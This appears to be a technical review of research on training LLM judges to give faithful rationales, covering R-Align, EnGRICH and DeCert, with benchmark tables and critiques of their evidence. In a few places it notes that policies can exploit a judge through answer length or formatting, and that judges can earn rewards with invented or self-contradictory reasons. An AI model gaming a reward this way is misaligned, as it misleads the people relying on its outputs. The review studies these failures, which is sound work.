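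How often such rationales are faulty depends on the task. For *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), models that knew whether an image was labelled persuasive wrote rationales for the label. An automatic check found that 22.6 per cent of these rationales didn't fit the image or didn't support the label. Models that don't know the label make such mistakes too, so knowing it can't be the cause of all of them. Correcting the faulty rationales made little difference to the student models trained on them. In the main setting, two of the four students became slightly more accurate and two slightly less. Wang and colleagues likewise trained an accurate image judge, RationalRewards, on rationales written to fit known preferences.

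Imitation seems to tolerate some bad rationales, but R-Align uses a reference rationale to decide which rationales are wrong. If the reference gives a false reason, a judge that gives the true reason fails the check. A valid rationale can fail even when the reference is sound, because the two may differ, as *Judging the Justification* objects.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it mostly theoretical, because strong models rarely fail the check. GPT-5-thinking comes from a different company and didn't see the labels, yet it missed the decisive reason in only 6.9 per cent of its correct verdicts on PPE. This is good evidence that Gemini's references aren't arbitrary. But on HelpSteer3, where the reasons come from people, the figure was 11.7 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.3 per cent on PPE and 12.4 on HelpSteer3) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning (8.7 and 12.5) show the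 same pattern.

These models therefore match the reasons Gemini supplied for users' votes on PPE more often than the reasons people gave for their own judgements, even though their verdicts agree with people least often on PPE. The comparison is rough because the two datasets contain different pairs, but it suggests that spurious correctness on PPE measures agreement with a strong model's reasons more than agreement with the user's own.

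RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ by 17 points on RewardBench 2 and 26 on PPE. They also differ by 19 points on HelpSteer3, where Gemini used the annotators' own comments, so the difference does not depend on label-conditioned references.

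## R-Align: training the judge and the policies it then trains

To train a judge, Lai and colleagues turn the fidelity score into a reward for a single judgement:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict is correct and the meta-judge accepts the rationale} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is a gated reward like RationaleRM's, but without partial credit. In the earlier group of eight judgements, only the three that cite empathy receive the reward. Once PPO's extra model has learned to predict the average reward of 0.375, these three get an advantage of roughly +0.63 and the other five get roughly −0.38.

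The gate is strict, but it is unlikely to make rewards too rare for the judge to learn from. Before training, Qwen3-14B would earn the gated reward on 44.5 per cent of HelpSteer3 pairs, compared with 74 per cent for the outcome-only reward. A yes-or-no reward varies most when it is given about half the time, so on average the gate gives the judge more to learn from.

The training data largely follow RM-R1's recipe. They consist of a cleaned subset of Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs, 8,000 pairs about code, 10,000 about mathematics, and the training portion of HelpSteer3. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the gold judgements in the same way as for the benchmarks. Only HelpSteer3 has human comments, so most of the gold judgements used in training are label-conditioned. The judge never reads the gold judgements, which affect its training only through the meta-judge's yes-or-no verdicts.

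### Choosing a cheaper meta-judge

Training requires a decision on every rationale the judge writes, and Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive for that. Lai and colleagues therefore tested how well four open models' decisions agreed with Gemini's, measured by F1 score. They chose OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed best on all three benchmarks.

When most rationales deserve to pass, F1 scores can make a meta-judge look better than it is. Lai and colleagues don't say which judge wrote the rationales for this test. If it was Qwen3-14B, and F1 measures agreement on accepted rationales, a program that accepted every rationale would get the scores in the first row below.

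| Meta-judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything (calculated) | 75.0 | 88.8 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4 | 89.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.2 | 89.5 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4 | 86.5 | 77.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5 | 90.7 | 84.3 |

On that assumption, Qwen3-8B is barely better than no check. GPT-OSS-120B is clearly better on HelpSteer3 and PPE, but its score of 90.7 on RewardBench 2 is less impressive than it looks.

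GPT-OSS-120B is also an odd choice of supervisor. Its spurious correctness as a judge on HelpSteer3 is 37.9 per cent, hardly better than the 40.0 per cent of the untrained Qwen3-14B, one of the two models it helps to train.

The arrangement can still work, because a meta-judge has an easier task than a judge. A judge needs some knowledge of history to notice that an essay wrongly blames the French Revolution mainly on Louis XVI. If the gold judgement already names this error, the meta-judge only has to read carefully to check whether a rationale mentions it. Wang and colleagues' small test for RM-NLHF also suggests this, since gpt-5-mini assessed rationales far better when it had a human critique to compare them with.

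Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found a similar benefit in a related task, choosing between two answers. Giving 11 open models a reference answer from GPT-4o raised their average accuracy from 73.7 to 79.1 per cent. With an older prompt that included the reference but gave little guidance on how to use it, they reached only 74.0 per cent. R-Align's meta-judge gets detailed instructions, but it compares rationales rather than answers, so the size of the benefit may differ. The meta-judge in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) is a closer match because it compares a judge's reason with a human one. It agreed with trained raters on 98.6 per cent of 300 cases, but these included only texts that both the judge and a person had rejected.

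A reference helps a model judge answers less when it conflicts with the model's own answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, had 13 models mark answers as right or wrong according to a given reference, and then replaced the reference with a false one. On science questions, GPT-4o marked 98.5 per cent of answers correctly with the true reference and 49.8 per cent with a randomly chosen false one, often rejecting answers that matched the false reference. Accuracy fell less when the replacement was more plausible, and hardly at all when it agreed with the model's own answer.

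R-Align's meta-judge could fail in the same way when a gold judgement defends a doubtful label. It might reject a rationale that agrees with the gold judgement or accept one that contradicts it, and either would add noise to the reward. Lee and colleagues did not test GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before answering. Reasoning seems to help, since Qwen3-30B lost 49 points on the same questions without it and 14 points with it.

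### Sounder reasons, and sometimes better verdicts

Lai and colleagues trained two judges from each of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, one outcome-only and one with R-Align, using the same data and settings. Gemini 3 Pro assessed the results, so an R-Align judge could not score well just by exploiting quirks of GPT-OSS-120B. It could still benefit from having trained against the kind of reasons Gemini gives, because Gemini wrote the references for both training and testing.

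The table gives label accuracy, followed by spurious correctness.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, before training | 74.1 / 40.0 | 87.9 / 20.1 | 65.2 / 36.9 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 75.5 / 46.9 | 88.1 / 29.0 | 65.7 / 45.7 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 / 29.2 | 92.0 / 14.6 | 65.7 / 26.9 |
| 8B, before training | 72.9 / 45.8 | 82.7 / 24.6 | 62.2 / 45.2 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 72.9 / 44.6 | 89.2 / 25.9 | 63.7 / 47.4 |
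| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 / 34.6 | 89.8 / 21.7 | 63.6 / 34.9 |

For the larger judge, outcome-only training improved the verdicts slightly but made the rationales considerably worse. Per 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, it produced 14 more correct verdicts but 44 fewer judgements in which both the verdict and the rationale were sound. R-Align produced 22 more correct verdicts and 95 more of these sound judgements.

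The smaller judge's accuracy hardly depended on which reward it was trained with. The two trained versions are within 0.6 points of each other on all three benchmarks, with R-Align 0.1 points behind on PPE. Their rationales differ much more, and R-Align's spurious correctness is 10 points lower on HelpSteer3 and 12.5 points lower on PPE. Outcome-only training did little harm to the rationales at this size, and spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 fell by about a point.

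The smaller judge may have started with fewer good reasons for its verdicts, and so had fewer to lose in training. A replication by another team fits this explanation. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) first used imitation to teach an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to list the differences between two answers, mark which ones matter, and judge by those. After this stage, its spurious correctness on pairs from HelpSteer3 was 10.8 per cent. Outcome-only training then raised this to 22.5 per cent, while accuracy rose from 74.5 to 75.1 per cent. Training with a gated reward instead lowered spurious correctness to 4.6 per cent and raised accuracy to 77.7 per cent. These levels aren't comparable with R-Align's, because a different model wrote the references, but they changed in the same direction as for the 14-billion-parameter judge.

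Chen and colleagues also avoided label-conditioned rationales. They withheld the label from the model that wrote their training references, and they discarded every case in which it reached the wrong verdict. This makes rationalisation less likely, but it also removes the pairs that are hardest for that model.

Some of R-Align's improvement could come from longer lists of true remarks rather than better judgement, because R-Align does not limit how many of the judge's points count towards the reward. The gated reward in *RightDiff* counts only as many points as the reference contains. When Chen and colleagues removed this limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, and spurious correctness was 6.8 per cent instead of 5.1 in those tests.

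StepFun, the Chinese company where most of the R-Align team works, uses the idea in its own models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on one of them, describes a meta-judge that lowers the judge's reward when a correct verdict rests on flawed logic. In a comparison over 200 training steps, the version with the meta-judge did 0.5 to 3 per cent better on every benchmark.

### Six policies and eight tests

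Lai and colleagues then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B with each of the six judges in the table. They used PPO, prompts from Chatbot Arena and the same settings for every copy.

The fixed reference answers that the policy has to beat come from STEP3-VL-10B, another StepFun model. Even a winning answer gets −1, the reward for a loss, if it exceeds the reference answer's length by too much. The limit is 60 per cent for short reference answers and falls gradually to 40 per cent for long ones. The policy's hidden reasoning doesn't count towards the length.

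The penalty blocks the most familiar way of exploiting a judge, so the experiment mainly tests whether policies find other ways, such as formatting. Because the fixed opponent never improves, a policy that comes to beat it every time gets the same reward for a good answer as for a better one.

Lai and colleagues tested the policies on eight benchmarks. AIME24 and AIME25 are mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, GPQA contains expert-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. IFBench checks whether answers follow precise instructions. WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 and MultiChallenge test general helpfulness and conversation, and language models grade their answers.

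| Benchmark | Start | 8B judge, untrained | 8B, outcome-only | 8B, R-Align | 14B judge, untrained | 14B, outcome-only | 14B, R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| AIME25 | 67.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| GPQA | 60.9 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.8 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
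| IFBench | 32.0 | 35.0 | 30.3 | 26.9 | 29.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| WildBench | 72.8 | 79.4 | 84.3 | 89.2 | 83.7 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 26.5 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 51.0 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| MultiChallenge | 42.9 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Average | 53.9 | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

Training the judge with R-Align instead of outcome-only training raised the policy's average score by 2.1 points for the smaller judge and 2.3 points for the larger one. The policy did better on six of the eight benchmarks in both cases. The smaller R-Align judge also trained a slightly better policy than the larger outcome-only judge.

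More surprisingly, training the judges on verdicts alone barely changed the policies' average scores compared with using untrained judges. This outcome-only training raised the smaller judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7 to 89.2 per cent, but the policy's average fell from 58.1 to 57.6. With the larger judge, the policy's average rose by only 0.3 points.

All the policies improved mainly in conversation. The R-Align policies led by 4 to 6 points on WildBench and Arena-Hard v2. These gains are the most consistent in the table, though they partly reflect the graders' preferences. Every policy's average fell on the first five benchmarks, whose answers a program can check. Among the three policies trained with 14-billion-parameter judges, the R-Align policy's average fell least, from 57.8 to 57.0. Among those trained with the smaller judges, the average fell least with the untrained judge,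 to 57.2, compared with 55.4 for R-Align and 53.7 for outcome-only training.

The largest loss for an R-Align policy was on IFBench. With the smaller judge, the score fell from 32.0 to 26.9, the lowest of any policy, although the untrained judge had raised it to 35.0. With the larger judge, R-Align and outcome-only training tied at 31.6. The paper's abstract lists instruction following among the areas with consistent gains, but IFBench is the only benchmark the table puts under that heading, and it shows no gain. Chatbot Arena prompts may seldom contain the precise constraints that IFBench tests, which would explain why none of the trained judges helped there, but not why the smaller R-Align judge did the most harm.

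The table includes only one policy per judge, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. For instance, the smaller R-Align judge's 5.9-point lead on AIME25 amounts to fewer than two problems. R-Align had the higher average at both sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference in averages, but this is only two comparisons.

### Whether fidelity predicts the policy

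Lai and colleagues also make a more general claim, that a judge's fidelity score predicts the quality of the policy it will train and that its accuracy does not. If this were true, developers could pick a judge without training a policy with each candidate. The evidence is a set of correlations between the judges' benchmark scores and their policies' average scores. A correlation of 1 means that the plotted points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

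The published figures match a sample of seven judges, the six above and RRM-32B. The paper doesn't report the average for RRM-32B's policy, but a value of about 54.8 reproduces the correlations. This is slightly above the starting average, so it may come from before the policy had fully collapsed. The last two rows of the table exclude RRM-32B.

| Correlation with policy average | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
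|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy, seven judges | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity, seven judges | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The difference between accuracy and fidelity as predictors depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. It has good accuracy but very low fidelity, and it produced the worst policy, so including it greatly weakens the correlation for accuracy and strengthens the one for fidelity. Without it, fidelity is still the better predictor, but accuracy is also fairly good. RRM-32B's policy may also have performed badly because of the mismatch between base models rather than because of bad rationales.

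With only seven judges, a correlation of 0.37 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9, even if the judges were independent. They are not, because Lai and colleagues trained four of them, and two more are the models those four started from. R-Align was designed to raise fidelity, and its judges trained the best policies, so the correlation largely repeats that finding.

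The results also reflect the judges' size. The 14-billion-parameter judges trained better policies than the 8-billion-parameter judges under every kind of training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, likewise found that the largest of its reward models, which ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters, gave the best results on Arena-Hard. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always give better Arena-Hard results.

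Among the six Qwen3 judges, the larger model with outcome-only training is the most informative case, because its accuracy and fidelity moved in opposite directions. Accuracy rose slightly on all three benchmarks, while fidelity fell by 4 to 8 points. If fidelity were the better guide to policy performance, the policy trained with this judge should have become worse. Its average score instead rose by 0.3 points, which is too little to count as an improvement but is not the expected decline.

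There is better evidence for the other half of the claim, that accuracy is a poor guide. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, running each pairing three times. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. However, the reward models did not write rationales, and the study used another reward model as a proxy for the true quality of the answers.

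Shang and colleagues explain the weak correlation by arguing that some errors matter more than others. Underrating an answer changes little if the policy almost never produces it. It can even help when the answer is mediocre and the policy produces it often, because the policy might otherwise converge on it. A reward model's usefulness therefore depends on the policy it trains, which a single accuracy or fidelity score for the judge can't capture.

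Some judges don't have a fidelity score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges of creative writing that reason before the verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges, which had outcome-only training, were more accurate at every size, but the verdict-only judges trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when its own training was stopped at 79.2 per cent accuracy than when it reached 82.3 per cent. One would expect this if its reasons got worse while its verdicts improved, but Raychev and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the reasons.

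The ratings came from a larger model that also gives only verdicts and may share the preferences of the verdict-only judges. When a different model compared some of the policies' answers, it favoured the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases. If the result holds up, the fidelity score could not have predicted it, because the score applies only to judges that write a rationale.

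## EnGRICH: checklists learned from a small set of human critiques

R-Align relies on a strong model to write most of its gold judgements, because reasons written by people are scarce and expensive. HelpSteer3 needed more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code.

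RM-NLHF's meta-judge extends these critiques to pairs that have none, but it predicts only a single number, so the judge can't tell from it which point it missed. In Li and colleagues' EnGRICH, the meta-judge writes a checklist for each pair and compares the judge's rationale with it point by point. They train on 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only a label, which cover general assistance, mathematics, code, safety, instruction following and writing.

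### A checklist writer and a checker

The meta-judge has two parts, both built on the same base model as the judge. The first is a checklist writer. To train it, Qwen3.7-Max, a large Alibaba model, turns each human critique into a reference checklist, and the writer learns to produce that checklist from only the prompt and the two answers. Because the writer sees neither the critique nor the label, it can't fit the checklist to a known verdict, as the writer of a label-conditioned rationale can. Each checklist has one to five points, and each point names one of the answers and makes a claim about it that a reader could verify.

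The second part is a checker, which compares the judge's rationale with the checklist and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. Suppose the point is that answer B gets a multiplication wrong. The point is matched if the rationale identifies the error, missing if it only describes B as less detailed, and incorrect if it describes B's calculation as correct. Partial coverage counts as missing. The checker learns from Qwen3.7-Max's marks on the untrained judge's rationales and stays fixed after that.

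### Why a misstatement costs more than an omission

Let $m$ be the number of matched points, $u$ the number missing and $e$ the number incorrect. The rationale takes a position on $m + e$ points and gets $m$ of them right, so its precision is $m/(m+e)$. The whole checklist has $m + u + e$ points, so its recall is $m/(m+u+e)$. Combining the two into an F1 score gives the keypoint score:

$$q = \frac{2m}{(m+e) + (m+u+e)} = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

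An incorrect point counts twice in the denominator because it lowers both precision and recall, while a missing point lowers only recall. In the advertising example, one of the four points was that reply A's hashtags are out of place. A rationale that covers the other three points scores 6/7 (0.86) if it ignores the hashtags and 6/8 (0.75) if it praises them. If no points match, the score is 0 either way.

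Remarks about anything outside the checklist don't affect the score. A judge therefore isn't penalised for making a valid point that the checklist lacks, as it would be under RM-NLHF's F1 score. But it can also invent a flaw without penalty, as long as the checklist doesn't mention the subject.

A correct verdict earns $1 + 0.5q$, a wrong one 0 and an invalid format −1, so this is a bonus reward with partial credit. Li and colleagues subtract the group's average reward but do not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the bonus affects the advantage. Suppose all eight judgements in a group are correct and well argued, but the meta-judge wrongly gives one of them $q = 0$. Its advantage is −0.44, compared with −2.65 under the standard GRPO formula, so the meta-judge's mistakes do less damage.

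The checklist can also favour the wrong answer, because it is written without seeing the label. A judge that repeats such a checklist and still names the right answer receives the full bonus, even though its reasons contradict its verdict. RationaleRM's judge often contradicted itself in this way when the two rewards were added. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happens with EnGRICH.

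### A second attempt when every verdict is wrong

If all eight verdicts are wrong, every reward is 0 and the judge learns nothing from the pair. EnGRICH then uses what Li and colleagues call guided exploration:

1. It picks one of the eight judgements at random and removes the verdict.
2. The judge reads the pair again, together with its old rationale, the checklist and the checker's marks. The instructions tell it to verify each point before using it. They reveal neither the correct label nor the fact that the first verdict was wrong.
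3. The judge writes one new judgement. If the verdict is now correct, the new judgement replaces the old one. Otherwise the group stays as it was.

Suppose the new judgement has a keypoint score of 0.6 and so gets a reward of 1.3. Its advantage is +1.14, and the seven wrong judgements get −0.16 each. The judge then learns to write the new judgement from the pair, without the checklist.

A judge would seldom produce such a text unaided, and large updates towards unlikely text can destabilise training. A damping term therefore reduces the new judgement's influence to about a twelfth of what its advantage would otherwise give it. Most of the update then makes the seven wrong judgements less likely.

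The new verdict can be right by luck. EnGRICH also doesn't require the new rationale to score higher than the old one, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a successful revision doesn't prove that the reasons are better. When a judge disagrees with a label all eight times, the label is sometimes wrong. Guided exploration then trains the judge to defend the worse answer, whereas outcome-only training would have skipped the pair.

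### How the checklist writer keeps learning

The writer's first lessons come only from HelpSteer3, but it has to produce checklists for safety questions and short stories as well. It therefore continues to train alongside the judge. For each label-only pair it writes four checklists, and the checker scores the judge's eight rationales against each of them. A checklist earns a higher reward if it gives higher scores to rationales that led to the correct verdict than to rationales that led to the wrong one:

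$$r = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \log\left(1 + e^{-(q_i - q_j)}\right)$$

$P$ contains every pair of rationales $(i, j)$ in which $i$ should rank above $j$, and $q_i$ and $q_j$ are their keypoint scores. The reward is −0.31 if every $q_i$ is 1 and every $q_j$ is 0, and −0.69 if the checklist gives all the rationales the same score. The reward excludes judgements from guided exploration because the judge wrote them with a checklist in view.

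On label-only pairs, this reward has the same blind spot as outcome-only training. In the group of eight judgements, three correct ones cite empathy, three correct ones cite bullet points and two are wrong. If the two wrong ones mention neither, a checklist with only empathy or only bullet points earns −0.50, while a checklist with both earns more, −0.41. The writer would learn to include bullet points because they helped the judge find the right letter.

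The 12,000 pairs with critiques counteract this because their reference checklists also rank the rationales, including those that share a verdict. If a checklist includes empathy but not formatting, the writer learns to put the empathy rationales first. Whether this carries over to the other 48,000 pairs would have to be tested.

### Accuracy compared with outcome-only training

Li and colleagues trained judges from Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, an open Google model. They trained the outcome-only judges with GRPO on the same 60,000 pairs and with the same settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes judges fine-tuned to imitate the human critiques. SCAN-HPD covers human preferences across many kinds of task, HREF covers instruction following, and LitBench and WQ-Arena cover writing.

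| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | SCAN-HPD | HREF | LitBench | WQ-Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 72.1 | 52.3 | 69.9 | 75.7 | 52.1 | 62.8 | 55.5 | 62.9 |
| 4B, imitation | 72.2 | 46.2 | 65.1 | 72.2 | 57.0 | 60.5 | 56.6 | 61.4 |
| 4B, outcome-only | 75.2 | 62.3 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 56.2 | 63.3 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| 4B, EnGRICH | 77.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 77.5 | 62.6 | 65.7 | 61.2 | 69.2 |
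| 12B, untrained | 71.3 | 44.1 | 65.8 | 76.0 | 57.8 | 67.0 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| 12B, imitation | 74.3 | 52.9 | 66.5 | 75.7 | 61.7 | 63.8 | 61.5 | 65.2 |
| 12B, outcome-only | 75.8 | 55.6 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 61.9 | 67.4 |
| 12B, EnGRICH | 77.7 | 59.9 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH beat outcome-only training on every benchmark for both judge sizes, by an average of 3.3 points for the smaller judge and 2.9 for the larger. It also beat Li and colleagues' own versions of RM-NLHF and RationaleRM's method. The RewardBench 2 scores look low beside R-Align's because Li and colleagues count an item as correct only if the good answer wins all three of its comparisons.

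Overlap between training and validation data may inflate the scores in the HelpSteer3 column. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after removing ties, multilingual pairs and duplicates, about 918 of the 1,553 remaining validation pairs also appear word for word in the dataset's training portion. If the version that Li and colleagues used has the same overlap, a judge can score well on it partly from memory. The overlap would also inflate measurements of rationale quality on HelpSteer3, in this paper and in others. The other six benchmarks don't have this problem, and EnGRICH's lead on them is at least as large on average.

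### What each part contributes

Li and colleagues removed one part of EnGRICH at a time. The table gives the average over the seven benchmarks, followed by the percentage of correct verdicts with a flawed rationale. As in RM-NLHF, a rationale counts as flawed if its core arguments overlap too little with the human critique.

| Version | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.2 / 28.1 | 70.3 / 17.1 |
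| No bonus for the keypoint score | 66.9 / 34.2 | 68.2 / 25.8 |
| No guided exploration | 68.3 / 30.5 | 69.3 / 19.9 |
| Checklist writer frozen after its first training | 66.2 / 33.9 | 66.7 / 23.0 |
| Checklists used only on the 12,000 pairs with critiques | 67.2 / 32.7 | 67.4 / 22.1 |

Freezing the checklist writer reduced accuracy the most. With the writer frozen, the larger judge scored below outcome-only training, which averaged 67.4. A weak checklist can therefore be worse than none, and a writer trained only on HelpSteer3 critiques seems to produce many weak ones on other material. The larger judge's entire gain in accuracy depended on continuing to train the writer, although Li and colleagues present this as one of several complementary parts.

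The larger judge's accuracy also did not improve when the checklists applied only to the pairs with critiques, while the smaller judge's still rose by 1.3 points. Similarly, in RM-NLHF's pilot, human critiques for half the pairs did not help until a meta-judge covered the other half.

Guided exploration adds about one point at each size. The ablation compares it with making no further attempt, so the gain could come from the extra attempt rather than from the checklist. Letting the judge write a ninth judgement without guidance would test which one is responsible.

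Rationales improved less than these percentages might suggest. In another test, GPT-5.5 split the judges' rationales and the human feedback into single claims and matched them one to one. On pairs that every compared judge got right, the smaller EnGRICH judge had an F1 score of 18 per cent and the larger 19 per cent, compared with 14 and 15 per cent without the keypoint bonus. Most of what the judges wrote still had no counterpart in the human feedback.

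### Imitating the critiques instead

The simplest use of 12,000 human critiques is to fine-tune the judge to write them. Li and colleagues trained the judges for three passes over the data to reproduce the human critique and the correct verdict. The smaller judge's average fell from 62.9 to 61.4 per cent, while the larger judge's rose from 63.1 to 65.2.

The smaller judge lost 6.1 points on RewardBench 2 and 4.7 on RM-Bench, both of which include mathematics and safety, but gained 4.9 on HREF. HelpSteer3's short critiques leave out the checking behind them, so a model that copies them learns to state conclusions without the reasoning needed to reach them. This probably hurts most on questions with a correct answer. It doesn't explain why the larger judge gained 8.8 points on RewardBench 2. That judge started from only 44.1 per cent there, so it may have had more to learn from any training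 in comparing answers.

Both judges did worse with imitation than with outcome-only training, but the comparison is uneven because imitation used a fifth of the pairs. *Critique-RL* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning mostly worked better than fine-tuning for models that criticise a solver's answers. Fine-tuning could even lower the solver's accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

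Hong and colleagues train a judge to imitate human reasons without copying their wording. The judge writes its own judgement, and a second copy of the model, which is also given the annotator's reason, computes how likely each possible next word is at every point. Training then shifts the judge's probabilities for each word towards the copy's. In one case, the annotator had called an answer difficult to read. The copy put almost all its probability on naming readability as a criterion, while the judge's was spread over several criteria.

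With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, this method averaged 77.7 per cent on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, against 76.1 for outcome-only training. The average rose to 79.0 when Hong and colleagues trained on only 30 per cent of the words in each judgement. They left out the words where the human reason had most increased the copy's certainty. They suspect that the omitted words teach the judge to memorise particular phrases.

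Hong and colleagues also replaced the human reasons with checklists written by Claude Opus 4.8, which were almost eight times as long. The average fell to 77.7 per cent. They suggest that the longer checklists dilute the decisive reason with criteria that had little to do with the preference. EnGRICH's limit of five points per checklist may help by reducing this dilution, though nobody has tested this.

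### How many critiques are needed

Li and colleagues repeated the training with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 critiques, using all 60,000 labelled pairs each time. Each increase, including the first 3,000, improved the judge's accuracy, the quality of its rationales and the correctness of the checklists.

Part of that first improvement may be due to Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than the writer and the checker. Both start as ordinary base models when there are no critiques, but with 3,000 critiques they learn from Qwen3.7-Max's checklists and marks as well as from the annotators' reasons. Giving Qwen3.7-Max the same pairs without the critiques would show how much the annotators' reasons add.

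GPT-5.5 judged the checklists for 200 examples from HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench, passing a checklist only if every point was true and concerned the right answer. Continued training raised the pass rate regardless of the number of critiques. However, the test does not penalize omissions, so a checklist containing only one true but trivial remark would pass.

The checker hardly benefited from more critiques. Li and colleagues conclude that an untrained base model might serve as the checker. This fits the evidence from R-Align that comparing a rationale with a reference is much easier than judging. Human critiques seem to matter mainly for deciding what belongs on the checklist.

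EnGRICH uses an outside model, Qwen3.7-Max, only for preparation, while RM-NLHF calls gpt-5-mini throughout training. But EnGRICH requires up to four checklists and 32 comparisons between a checklist and a rationale for every pair. Li and colleagues report that the added training time is similar to RM-NLHF's. The finished judge works without the meta-judge, and its judgements are about as long as the other judges'.

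### Policies trained with the judge

Li and colleagues used the 12-billion-parameter judges to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 prompts. The rewards came from the same kind of tournament as in RM-NLHF's experiment. IFEval measures how often an answer obeys every instruction that a program can check, such as a word limit. AlpacaEval 2 compares models' answers to general requests and corrects for the answers' length. The last column covers only the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2.

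| Policy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Trained with the outcome-only judge | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Trained with the EnGRICH judge | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The policy trained with the EnGRICH judge beat the one trained with the outcome-only judge on all three tests, by 2.2 to 3.3 points. The IFEval result is the most interesting because a program does the grading, so a language model's biases can't affect the score. Training with the outcome-only judge made the policy slightly worse at following instructions than it was before training, while the EnGRICH judge made it better. A checklist that names a broken instruction trains the judge to look for one, so a policy can't get a high score with fluent prose alone.

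R-Align's smaller judge had the opposite effect on IFBench, a similar test. This may be because R-Align's policies trained on prompts from Chatbot Arena conversations, or because EnGRICH's training data included 6,000 instruction-following pairs. The outcome-only judge trained on the same pairs, so they can't by themselves explain its lower IFEval score.

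## DeCert: judging a rationale without a reference

RM-NLHF, RationaleRM, R-Align and EnGRICH all compare a judge's rationale with reasons from people or a stronger model. But a sound rationale can differ from the reference, because one answer can be better than another in several ways. A poor rationale can also resemble the reference. In the advertising example, the annotators may have misread the limit, and a rationale that made the same mistake would resemble theirs. Sun, Bai and colleagues raise both objections in *Judging the Justification* and propose DeCert, which scores a rationale without a reference.

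### One verdict, several reasons

People can agree on a label for different reasons, as research on natural language inference shows. In this task, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators chose the same label for very different reasons on about 13 per cent of items. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that two annotators who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label, but that a shared label predicted the reason less reliably.

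Even the same person can keep a label but change the reason for it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had annotators judge statements against a text and against an image. On items where the pattern of disagreement differed between the two, annotators kept their label in 391 cases and changed their reason in 157 of these. This is less surprising given that the evidence had changed too. Still, preference data leaves more room for different reasons, because two long answers usually differ in more ways than two sentences do.

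Lai and colleagues reply that strong models rarely fail R-Align's check, and they take this as a sign that good preference data have a fairly objective logic. The models' agreement with the gold judgements is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled those judgements and other strong models probably weigh criteria similarly.

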